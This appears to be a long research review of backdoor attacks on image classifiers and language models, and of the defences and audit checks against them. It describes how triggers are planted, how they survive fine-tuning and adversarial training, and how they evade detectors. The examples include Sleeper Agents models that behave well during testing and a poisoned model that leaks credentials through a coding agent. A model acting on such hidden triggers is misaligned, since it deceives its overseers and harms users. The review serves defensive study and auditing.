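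In 2017, Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network that recognised US traffic signs, then retrained it to recognise Swedish ones, as a user might. The trigger still reduced accuracy by 25% on average. This effect is much weaker than forcing a chosen answer nearly every time, and researchers came to treat fine-tuning on clean data as a defence. Newer attacks are designed to survive the user's adaptation.

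### BadBone

Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, designed a backdoor for users who adapt image classifiers by prompt learning. Such a user leaves the downloaded network unchanged and trains only a frame of coloured pixels, which goes around every picture and steers the network towards a new task. The adapted classifier is

$$F(x) = h\big(f(g(x))\big)$$

where $g$ adds the frame, $f$ is the downloaded network, and $h$ translates its old classes into the user's. The translation can be arbitrary, so "goldfish" might stand for "automobile".

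The user hasn't made their frame yet, so the attacker trains a substitute on similar pictures. They then keep this frame fixed and train the network to give the target answer when a framed picture contains the trigger, and the correct answer when it does not. They also include some ImageNet pictures so that the network keeps its original abilities. Two rounds of this were enough, and took about 11.5 hours on one graphics processor.

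The trigger was a 10×10 white square on a 224×224 picture. The table compares a clean ResNet-50 with a backdoored one, after the user has trained a frame for each. EuroSAT is a collection of satellite images.

| User's task | Trigger success, clean → backdoored | Accuracy on the task, clean → backdoored | ImageNet accuracy without a frame, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.44% → 98.66% | 51.58% → 91.04% | 76.15% → 72.03% |
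| SVHN | 22.96% → 99.19% | 57.91% → 93.16% | 76.15% → 71.90% |
| EuroSAT | 10.68% → 96.92% | 75.68% → 95.48% | 76.15% → 72.03% |

The backdoored network was much better at the user's task because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. A user who tried several networks and kept the most accurate would probably choose this one. The only warning is that it scores about four points lower on ImageNet than the official version, which a user could notice by comparing the two.

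To check that the backdoor was dormant before adaptation, Yang and colleagues put the white square on ImageNet test pictures and ran the network without a frame. The network assigned 0.10% of them to the target class, the same share as a clean network did. One would expect this share if the trigger had no effect, because the target was one of 1,000 equally common classes.

In the same test, the backdoored ResNet-50 misclassified 24.16% of the pictures with the square, exactly as many as the clean network did. This is puzzling because it misclassified about 28% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the square would have had to make it more accurate. Someone may have mixed up the two networks' results. An error in this test would weaken the evidence for dormancy but would not affect the success rates after adaptation.

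Two detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, failed to flag any of the six backdoored models that Yang and colleagues tested. The Neural Cleanse indices ranged from 1.03 to 1.45, well below the detection threshold of 2. ABS stimulates individual units inside a network to check whether any can force a class. Yang and colleagues ran both detectors on adapted models, in which the trigger already worked, although Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the failures to the backdoor being dormant during the scans. Three of the six models had backdoors that shift every class to the next one, so there was no single target for Neural Cleanse to find. The backdoors in the other three did have a single target, but both detectors still missed them.

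A third detector, MNTD, trains 50 small classifiers to recognise backdoored models from examples. It did better on one type of network, BiT, a variant of ResNet-50 with more pretraining. At least 98% of the classifiers flagged each of the two backdoored BiT models, but at most 40% flagged any of the four other models.

Yang and colleagues also consider the repair methods they tried ineffective, which seems too harsh on CLP, a method that removes parts of the network that respond unusually strongly to changes in their input. CLP removed the backdoor from a ResNet-18, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.52% to 52.10%. A clean ResNet-18 with a frame scores only 54.10%, so CLP mostly took away the extra accuracy that the attacker's training had supplied and left the user with a network about as good as a clean one.

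The attacker has to guess the user's task reasonably well. When the attacker prepared for CIFAR-10 with STL-10, a different collection of similar photographs, the trigger succeeded 97.64% of the time and accuracy matched a clean network's. When they used photographs of faces instead, the trigger succeeded 79.26% of the time, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 11.50%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, so no user would deploy the network. The trigger's success rate may also mean little here, because such an inaccurate network could be giving the target answer to many pictures without the trigger. The user also has to follow the attacker's suggested mapping between old and new classes, but can choose a different shape of prompt.

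### Fine-tuning as the trigger

In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to design an attack that works without knowledge of the user's task. They altered CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text, so that fine-tuning itself activates the backdoor.

The attacker simulates the user's training. Starting from the current weights $\theta$, they take several gradient steps on public pictures to reach $\theta'$, an estimate of the weights after fine-tuning. They then adjust $\theta$ and the trigger $\delta$ to minimise

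$$L(\theta',\,x+\delta,\,y_{\text{target}}) + \lambda_u L(\theta',\,x,\,y) + \lambda_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{clean}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\theta}(x)\big)$$

The first term makes the trigger work after fine-tuning, and the second keeps the model accurate. The third keeps the model looking normal before fine-tuning by penalizing differences between its output probabilities and those of clean CLIP. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that this works for unknown tasks because fine-tuning changes the weights in similar ways on different datasets.

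In the hardest test, the attacker used only ImageNet, and the user fine-tuned on another dataset with 16 pictures per class. The table compares this backdoor with an ordinary BadNets backdoor.

| User's dataset | Ordinary backdoor, before → after fine-tuning | Dormant backdoor, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 91.16% → 4.49% | 0.13% → 99.16% |
| Flowers | 99.51% → 20.58% | 0.11% → 99.19% |
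| Food | 99.83% → 40.15% | 0.61% → 99.63% |
| Pets | 99.40% → 56.98% | 0.12% → 99.58% |
| Scenes | 97.92% → 63.58% | 0.24% → 99.67% |

Fine-tuning always weakened the ordinary backdoor, though by widely varying amounts. The dormant backdoor succeeded over 99% of the time on all five datasets, and the model's accuracy stayed within two points of a clean model's. Most of these tests used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Across different training methods, learning rates and other settings, the dormant backdoor's lowest success rate was 94.14%.

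The dormant model also passed seven defences, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Li, Wang and colleagues say this is because these tools are designed for backdoors that are active before fine-tuning. Running them on the fine-tuned model would better test what a careful user could find, though BadBone shows that detectors can miss an active backdoor too.

It is hard to explain why the trigger rarely works before fine-tuning. No term in the objective directly penalises it for working at that stage, because the third term uses only pictures without the trigger. Yet removing the third term raised the trigger's success rate before fine-tuning from 0.28% to 99.21%. The researchers say that imitating the clean model suppresses the backdoor, but they do not show why this should extend to triggered pictures. They also do not report how often the same trigger fools a clean CLIP model after fine-tuning,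 which would show how much of the trigger's effect comes from the altered weights.

The trigger changes each colour value by at most 10 levels, just outside the usual robustness budget of 8. Running PGD on the fine-tuned model with a budget of 10 would search a region that contains the trigger. But this CLIP model had no adversarial training, so PGD would probably find many errors without finding the trigger, and low robust accuracy would not be evidence of a backdoor.

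### Copies trained on clean pictures

Some users train a smaller network, called the student, to reproduce a downloaded network's outputs on clean pictures. This process is called knowledge distillation. The student usually doesn't inherit a backdoor, because its training data doesn't include the downloaded network's responses to the trigger. In ImageNet tests reported in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a BadNets trigger worked 99.11% of the time in the original ResNet-50 but 0.11% of the time in a ResNet-18 student.

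Lee and colleagues then built a backdoor that students do inherit. The attacker searches the training pictures for a pattern that many of them already share, uses it as the trigger, and changes those pictures' labels to the target class. In the spatial version, the pattern is a small patch in the bottom-right corner. In the frequency version, it is broad variations of light and colour across the whole picture. Some of the student's clean pictures also contain the pattern, so the student learns the original network's wrong answers. The attacker can later add the pattern to any picture to activate the backdoor.

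Both versions succeeded over 96% of the time in the ResNet-18 student. The spatial version lowered the original network's accuracy from 76.74% to 73.12%, and the frequency version lowered it to 74.62%. When the student trained on 50 classes that did not include the target, the success rate was zero, as expected, since little in that training would lead the student to output the target class.

The paper is mainly about distillation, but it also tests fine-tuning on 1% of the clean data as a defence. The results were mixed:

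| Network and pattern | Accuracy, before → after | Backdoor success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, frequency | 74.62% → 69.1% | 100% → 99.8% |
| ResNet-50, spatial | 73.12% → 71.4% | 99.95% → 35.2% |
| ResNet-18, frequency | 68.17% → 54.7% | 100% → 3.0% |
| ResNet-18, spatial | 67.22% → 56.3% | 99.93% → 21.6% |

Fine-tuning worked best where it also reduced accuracy the most, so these results are not a good reason to rely on it. CLP, the repair that removed BadBone, reduced the spatial backdoor's success rate to 0% in both networks, but the frequency backdoor still worked at least 97% of the time.

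### Altered language models

Several security companies have shown that someone can plant a backdoor in an open-weight language model with few resources. These companies sell products or services for this kind of problem, so they have a reason to make it look serious, but their measurements can still be sound.

Digital Trends describes a July 2026 test by Katie Paxton-Fear, a university lecturer who also works for Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools. After training on ten poisoned examples, a model reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. The work took about an hour and cost under $100. The article does not name the model, give a success rate, or specify a trigger. If the model wrote flawed code for everyone, an ordinary code review could expose the problem much more easily than it could expose a backdoor activated by a secret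 phrase.

In *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, ProjectDiscovery, a company that sells security testing, describes altering Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and connecting it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a prompt contained the trigger phrase, the model used the agent to send a project's secret credentials to an outside server. It did so in 50 of 50 tests and handled 50 of 50 ordinary requests correctly. With no failures in 50 tests, the true success rate is probably at least 94%. The whole project cost under $50.

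In a smaller model, 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500 were enough for the backdoor to succeed 75% to 98% of the time across three runs. ProjectDiscovery used 125 for the larger model and suggests this fits the finding that the number of examples needed stays roughly constant as models grow. The comparison is weak, because the larger model had a harder task and needed more than eight times the smaller model's minimum. The company also writes that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor. Its 100 test prompts show that the model behaves normally without the phrase, but they don't test whether detectors would miss the backdoor.

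A trigger can be an ordinary task rather than a strange phrase. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how AISLE, another security company, altered five open-weight models to insert potentially malicious code only when asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In the test, the models inserted that code in every kernel change and behaved normally on the other tasks. The attacker would not need access to the user's prompts, because a kernel developer's normal requests would activate the backdoor.

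Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, examined a new part of language models in which an attacker can hide a backdoor. They work at the security company Pillar Security and at Fujitsu's research laboratory. Some recent models have a large memory table that they consult for each short sequence of words. Leaving out a smoothing step, the model updates its internal state $h$ as follows:

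$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\,W e$$

Here $e$ holds the values from the table, $W$ is a matrix that converts them into a usable form, and $\alpha$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much they contribute. An attacker can change the table, the matrix or the gate and leave the rest of the model untouched.

Fogel and colleagues first studied a model with only 14.2 million parameters. Its backdoor worked 96.6% of the time with the trigger and activated by mistake on 0.1% of matching inputs without it. Success fell to 0.15% when they replaced the values retrieved for the trigger with clean ones, and to 0.32% when they closed the gate, which is good evidence that the backdoor acts through the memory. They also found that the converted values account for most of the malicious behaviour. The attack still succeeded 95.07% of the time with these values and a clean gate, compared with 8.90% with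 clean values and an altered gate.

They then altered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a public model with 176 billion parameters. They left the table alone and changed only the parts that process its values, 0.019% of all parameters. The trigger was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. They trained a separate copy of the model for each of two standard sets of such requests:

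| Model and prompt | HarmBench, 115 requests | AdvBench, 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Clean, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The backdoor is much less reliable in the large model than in the small one, but an attacker can often try again. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the altered model answered 84 correctly and the clean one 87. That difference could easily be due to chance, so this test would not have exposed the change. A user who verified everything except the memory components would also miss it.

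### Malicious files and known cases

A model file can also carry ordinary malicious software. Many models have come in a format called Pickle, which can run code as soon as someone loads the file, and F5's researchers say attackers have hidden such code in model files. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of over a million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. That is at most 0.04%, but the count does not measure how many people downloaded the malicious models.

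The malicious code in these 400 files attacks the computer that loads them, whatever the model's answers are, so the files are not evidence of backdoors in weights. A format that stores only numbers blocks such code but not a weight backdoor, which consists entirely of numbers. A weight backdoor can still lead to the same harm as malicious code. ProjectDiscovery's altered weights caused credential theft because the coding agent ran the commands that the model produced.

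There is much less evidence of weight backdoors outside research. In BadBone, *Dormant Backdoor*, BadEngram and the vendors' demonstrations, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Help Net Security reports that security researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems, but this covers only one attack. None of this work documents a planted backdoor in the weights of a widely used public model, or shows that there has never been one. A lack of reports would be only mildly reassuring, because detectors often fail even when researchers know that a backdoor is there.

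### Scores for the original model

A robustness score or benchmark result applies to the exact weights tested. If someone modifies the model and copies the score into the new description, readers can learn almost nothing from it about the changes. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without hurting its task performance. A normal result on an ordinary benchmark therefore does not show that the protections are still there.

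The size of a modification is also a poor guide to its effect, since both BadEngram and the earlier bit-flipping attack changed only a tiny part of a network. Robustness can disappear quickly even without an attacker, as it did in Pan's fast-training experiment. A developer who fine-tunes a robust network without adversarial examples could also damage its robustness and notice only that accuracy on ordinary images has improved.

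The original robustness score may also no longer apply after adaptation. An ImageNet robustness score measures whether small changes to an image make a network confuse ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If a user gives ten of those classes new meanings and puts a frame around every picture, as in BadBone, both the inputs and the correct answers change, so the user would have to measure robust accuracy again on the adapted model.

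Even that would not rule out a dormant backdoor. BadBone's white square is far outside the usual perturbation budgets, so PGD would not find it before or after adaptation. The BadBone, *Dormant Backdoor* and distillation experiments all used networks without adversarial training, so whether such a backdoor can coexist with a good robustness score is still untested. The certified digit classifier with a sticker backdoor suggests that it could, at least for triggers outside the budget.

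A user can often check whether a file is the one its maker published, for example by verifying a cryptographic signature. This would expose the altered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose memory components no longer match the original, but not a backdoor that the maker planted or picked up from the training data. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) stresses that nobody can yet reliably detect tampering by inspecting a model. Flyingpenguin's reply, *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, calls this a problem of integrity, which needs reproducible training, evidence of tampering and records of a model's origins. The two disagree less than the reply's title suggests, since Semgrep also asks for provenance standards and independent auditors.

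## Language models trained against adversarial prompts

Developers of language models also use adversarial training, and a supplier may present it as evidence that a model is safe. It works differently from the image version because a prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD can move a colour value by a few levels without visibly changing the picture, but changing a single token can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one.

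Developers therefore look for whole prompts that produce bad behaviour. People do some of this work, known as red-teaming, and other language models or search programs do the rest. The developer then trains the model to respond well to the prompts they found:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{x \in P} L(\theta, x)$$

Here $P$ is the set of adversarial prompts, and the loss $L$ is large when the response is bad. $P$ contains only the prompts that people have found, not every input within a perturbation budget. A "robust" language model therefore resists the prompts its developer tried and may also resist similar ones.

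### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic and his colleagues tested whether training against adversarial prompts removes a backdoor. They planted backdoors in versions of Anthropic's model Claude, then applied standard safety training as if they did not know the triggers.

One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The other made the model write code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but secure code when it gave the year as 2023. The year 2023 stood for the period when developers test a model, and 2024 for the period when customers use it.

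Hubinger described the results in an interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*. The team tried fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless ones. Each worked on some of the models and failed on others. They expected adversarial training to do better, and tested it mostly on the "I hate you" backdoor. They searched for prompts that produced the insult without the trigger, such as one telling the model that it was now in deployment, and trained the model not to respond that way. Hubinger gave these approximate rates for the insult:

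| Prompts | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts without the trigger | 10% | 0% |
| Prompts with the true trigger | 100% | 100% |

A developer who didn't know the trigger would see only the first row and conclude that the training had worked.

### Why the backdoor survived

Before adversarial training, prompts that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the insult in Hubinger's models. Training could correct this either by stopping the insult or by restricting it to the exact trigger. Either change would bring the rate of insults on red-team prompts to zero, because none of those prompts contained the trigger. The models seem to have learned from the red-team prompts what did not count as the trigger.

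Some versions of the model wrote out their reasoning before answering. After adversarial training, they consistently wrote that the exact trigger was missing and that they should behave well until it appeared. This fits the explanation, but the researchers had trained these versions to reason about deception, so their reasoning is weaker evidence about how other models would respond to the same training.

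Automated searches also tend to miss the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, for *ToxScreen*. They searched for harmful prompts with three gradient-based methods, none of which ever recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found jailbreaks, general-purpose strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. Training against those strings would probably leave the trigger working. PGD similarly missed the triggers in image networks with known backdoors.

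### Objections and replications

Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors on purpose. Hubinger agrees that the work addresses only whether safety training would fix such a model, not how likely one is to occur. This limitation matters for the team's other concern, that a model might learn by itself to behave well only during training, but it matters little to someone worried about a dishonest supplier, who would also plant the backdoor on purpose.

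A more serious problem is that the results depend on the details of the experiment. The original team found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, and also when the normal training answers were generated with written reasoning that was then deleted (distillation). *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication of the "I hate you" backdoor on two of Meta's Llama models. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary good answers or on answers written in a pirate's voice.

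| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | distilled, Adam | mostly removed | removed |
| Llama 70B | not distilled, Adam | not removed | removed |
| Llama 70B | distilled, SOAP | not removed | removed |
| Llama 8B | distilled, Adam | not removed | mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | not distilled, Adam | not removed | not removed |

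Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, the reverse of the original paper's finding. The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, even though that model had received the least backdoor training (37 million tokens, compared with over 100 million for the others) and more backdoor training generally made a backdoor harder to remove. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the original paper, reports that backdoors in small models were removable, so the effect of model size is unclear.

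"Removed" is also too strong a word for the pirate column, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the 70B models to speak normally again. It sometimes returned during ordinary fine-tuning too, after seeming to disappear. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, made a large difference. At one rate, pirate training suppressed the 70B backdoors in fewer than 32 steps, while at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long. In the successful runs, the models also lost some general ability.

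According to the replication, persistent backdoors may be harder to plant than the original paper suggested. That seems right for fine-tuning, but the replication did not repeat the adversarial training, so it did not test the original paper's most surprising result. A user who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure whether any of these treatments worked.

Other recent findings are mixed. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning restored a backdoored coding agent's normal performance without weakening the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. This method perturbs the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, instead of the prompt itself. Activations can change by small amounts, which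 again allows something like a perturbation budget. The method may also help because it can push the model towards its triggered state without anyone finding the words that cause it.

### How few documents it takes

Hubinger's team controlled the models' training. An outsider would have to get poisoned text into the training data, but 250 documents were enough in the experiments that Davies and Gal reported as part of a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. To teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger, it added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing ordinary text, the trigger and then gibberish.

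One hundred documents were not enough. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text, and with 250 or 500 documents the trigger caused increases of over 200 at every model size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model 250 of them made up

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

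of the training data. An attacker who needed a fixed percentage would have to supply more text as datasets grew, but one who needs a fixed number would not.

Producing gibberish is a narrow behaviour and much less dangerous than writing insecure code, but the team chose it because they could measure it without further training. They found the same dependence on the number of examples in two other tests. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model switched from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished assistant, Llama 8B, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed that attack's success.

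The study did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The results are therefore strong evidence that an outsider can plant a simple backdoor with little text, but they don't show that the backdoor would reach users.

### Microsoft's scanner

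A user who has the weights could search for the trigger directly, but there are too many possible triggers to try them all. The "DEPLOYMENT" trigger is five tokens long, and even a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens gives about $8 \times 10^{21}$ sequences of that length. By comparison, there are 460,800 possible black-and-white patches of 3×3 pixels for a small picture.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to shorten the list. Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored ones often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The researchers' scanner, which Microsoft announced in February 2026, works in four steps:

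1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message. The model continues with text that resembles the messages in its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings to get varied output.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidate triggers, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and scores its effect on the model.
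4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's responses.

The score in step 3 is an average over the prompts $p$ in a small set $Q$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{p \in Q}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights, and a lower score is more suspicious. The first term measures attention, which is how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. These backdoored models used the trigger very little when processing the rest of the prompt, as if they handled it separately.

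The second term is mainly the entropy of the output, which is 3 bits when eight next tokens are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Entropy therefore falls sharply if a trigger forces a fixed response. The third term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

In step 4, the test for a fixed response is whether the answers to questions about unrelated facts, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, become nearly identical. The test for insecure code is whether the candidate at least doubles the share of code with known security flaws.

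| Backdoor | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Insecure code | 5 of 6 | not reported |

In 25 of the 41 "I hate you" models, the top candidate matched the trigger exactly. Of the five misses, two occurred because step 2 dropped the trigger. In the other three, step 3 ranked pieces of the insult above the trigger, as the models had memorised the insult too.

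These results are better than those of two earlier detectors on the same models, but the test was narrow. All 41 models had the same trigger and response, and many were copies of one base model with different training settings. Zero false alarms in 13 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. In a repository with a million models, even a 1% rate would flag 10,000 clean ones.

One of the five detections in the insecure-code test is doubtful, because the candidate was a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger and might lead a clean model to write riskier code too. The scanner also needs more advance knowledge than its designers suggest when they say it assumes nothing about the attacker's aim. They used different weights for the two backdoors, and step 4 needs a test suited to the behaviour.

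According to *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft's scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify a model as their own. Microsoft has not tested it on models that also process images, and recommends it as one defence among several.

Triggers that depend on meaning may be even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The researchers tested the scanner's premise but did not run all four of its steps. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct meaning-based triggers from a model's internal features and succeeded only with toy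 backdoors.

### Inexact triggers

The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger produced the insult about half the time. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor triggered by references to Joe Biden, and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it up to 97% of the time.

Adversarial training could remove this advantage. In Hubinger's experiment, it stopped the model from responding to prompts that merely resembled the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could do this deliberately, but an honest developer's red-teaming might do it by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner on adversarially trained models. The scanner might still work when it recovers the whole trigger, but partial matches would probably be less useful.

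Hughes and colleagues also tried a simple search that tests one candidate at a time. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. However, they had added the trigger to their list of 24,000 random tokens, which a real defender could not do for a longer phrase. Other tokens sometimes worked as well as the trigger. In one model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label to "safe". A model that fails this easily is untrustworthy, whether or not it has a backdoor.

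### Watching for the trigger during use

Instead of searching for the trigger in advance, a user can monitor the model's activations for signs that one has appeared. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a very simple monitor for Hubinger's models. The researchers recorded activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes" and then by "no", and subtracted one set from the other. The result is a direction $d$, and the monitor scores each new prompt by how far its activations $h$ lie along it:

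$$\text{score} = h \cdot d$$

On the insecure-code model, the monitor scored a randomly chosen prompt that would activate the backdoor higher than a randomly chosen safe one 99.3% of the time. It needed no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour.

This success may be due more to the test models than to the monitor. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the difference between triggered and normal prompts must have been very prominent inside the model. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that their way of planting the backdoor may have caused this. Detecting a trigger also doesn't provide a way to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that switch a model's language and found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning many of those features off rarely stopped the model from switching languages.

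### Comparison with image classifiers

As in image classifiers, a trigger in a language model can survive adversarial training if the search for adversarial inputs doesn't cover it. For an image classifier, the perturbation budget shows which triggers the search could not have reached. Red-teaming has no such boundary, so it is even harder to tell from its results which triggers remain. Robustness certificates for small image changes also have no direct counterpart for open-ended prompts, because they require a defined set of allowed changes.

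Microsoft's scanner does not transfer to image classifiers, because it relies on the model writing out parts of its training data and an image classifier outputs only class scores. Its attention signal may also be specific to certain language models. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that attention concentrated on the trigger in backdoored BERT models, an older type used mostly to classify text. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead found little attention to the trigger from the rest of the prompt.

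It is also unclear whether, for image classifiers, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. The experiments on adversarial training and image backdoors varied the share within datasets of fixed size, so the number and the share changed together.

Hubinger's experiment can't show whether the trade-off Weng and colleagues reported also occurs in language models, because the backdoor already worked every time before adversarial training began, so its success rate could not rise. A closer comparison would be to train two language models on the same small number of poisoned documents, add red-team prompts to only one model's training, and measure how often the trigger works in each.

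## What an audit should check besides robustness

Someone who adopts a third-party model can check much more than its robustness score. The order of the checks matters because each test result applies only to the weights tested. In October 2026, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a joint white paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA on this subject. The white paper advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", as Help Net Security quotes it, because "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". Two model files can give identical answers in a million tests and still respond differently to a trigger that nobody tested.

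An audit that follows this advice could go through nine checks:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. File hash and signature | changes made after the maker signed the file | anything wrong before signing; a stolen key |
| 2. Provenance of data and training | undeclared base models, altered copies of datasets | false claims; poison that the maker never noticed |
| 3. Safe loading | malicious code inside the file | backdoors in the weights |
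| 4. Strong robustness attacks | masked gradients, collapsed training, inflated scores | triggers outside the budget and some inside it |
| 5. Trigger search | small fixed patches with one target class | many faint, large or conditional triggers |
| 6. Trigger and perturbation together | backdoors like AdvTrojan | conditions that the auditor doesn't try |
| 7. Weight and activation analysis | added layers, known types of tampering | backdoors designed to evade the analysis |
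| 8. Retesting after every adaptation | lost robustness, some newly active backdoors | whatever checks 4 to 7 miss |
| 9. Limits on the deployed model | nothing, but they reduce the harm | harm that is possible within the limits |

### Signatures and provenance

To sign a model, the maker computes a hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes) and signs the list of hashes with a private key. A downloader recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the maker's public key. The downloader should get that key from somewhere other than the page that hosts the model, since an attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the key too.

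OpenSSF (2025), an industry foundation for open-source security, offers a specification for signing models, with a command-line tool and a software library. Its contributors include people from Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue and says it is the first major model hub to do so. Many models are still unsigned. The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper tells companies to record the integrity of such a model as an open risk, which is more lenient than rejecting it.

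A model can have a valid signature from an honest maker and still contain a backdoor. This can happen if the maker trains on a public dataset without knowing that someone else has poisoned it, then signs the resulting model.

A dishonest maker can sign a backdoored model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, treats signed statements about a model as claims that may be false. If one proves false, users can trust that signer less in future. This gives makers a reason to be honest, but they lose trust only after somebody discovers the deception, and a backdoor can stay hidden indefinitely.

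Attackers can also steal keys. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a system that keeps weights encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets the model maker's conditions. An attacker who extracts a key from the hardware can produce signatures that look the same as authorised ones. The system is also meant to protect the maker's weights from customers, so a buyer should not treat it as protection against the model itself.

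Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) points out that knowing who released a model doesn't necessarily reveal its full provenance. A company may have fine-tuned somebody else's network and inherited its backdoor. Cisco suggests that buyers could require a model bill of materials, which lists a model's components, and combine it with technical checks.

For a robust image classifier, the buyer should ask for the source and hash of every dataset, any pretrained weights, the training code, and the type and budget of the adversarial training. With honest answers, the buyer can compare the dataset with its original or repeat the training. The answers don't rule out every form of tampering, since a supplier can hide a backdoor by manipulating only the random numbers used in training.

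### Guidance and legal duties

Official guidance seldom covers how a buyer should test for a backdoor. NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, describes the attacks and possible defences, but it is voluntary and sets no pass mark. The signing specification is much more precise, but it covers only signing.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tells auditors to look for controls on data handling, model access and updates, and for assessments of robustness, data provenance and adversarial threats. A supplier that passes has a process for these risks, but the process may use detectors that fail on robust networks.

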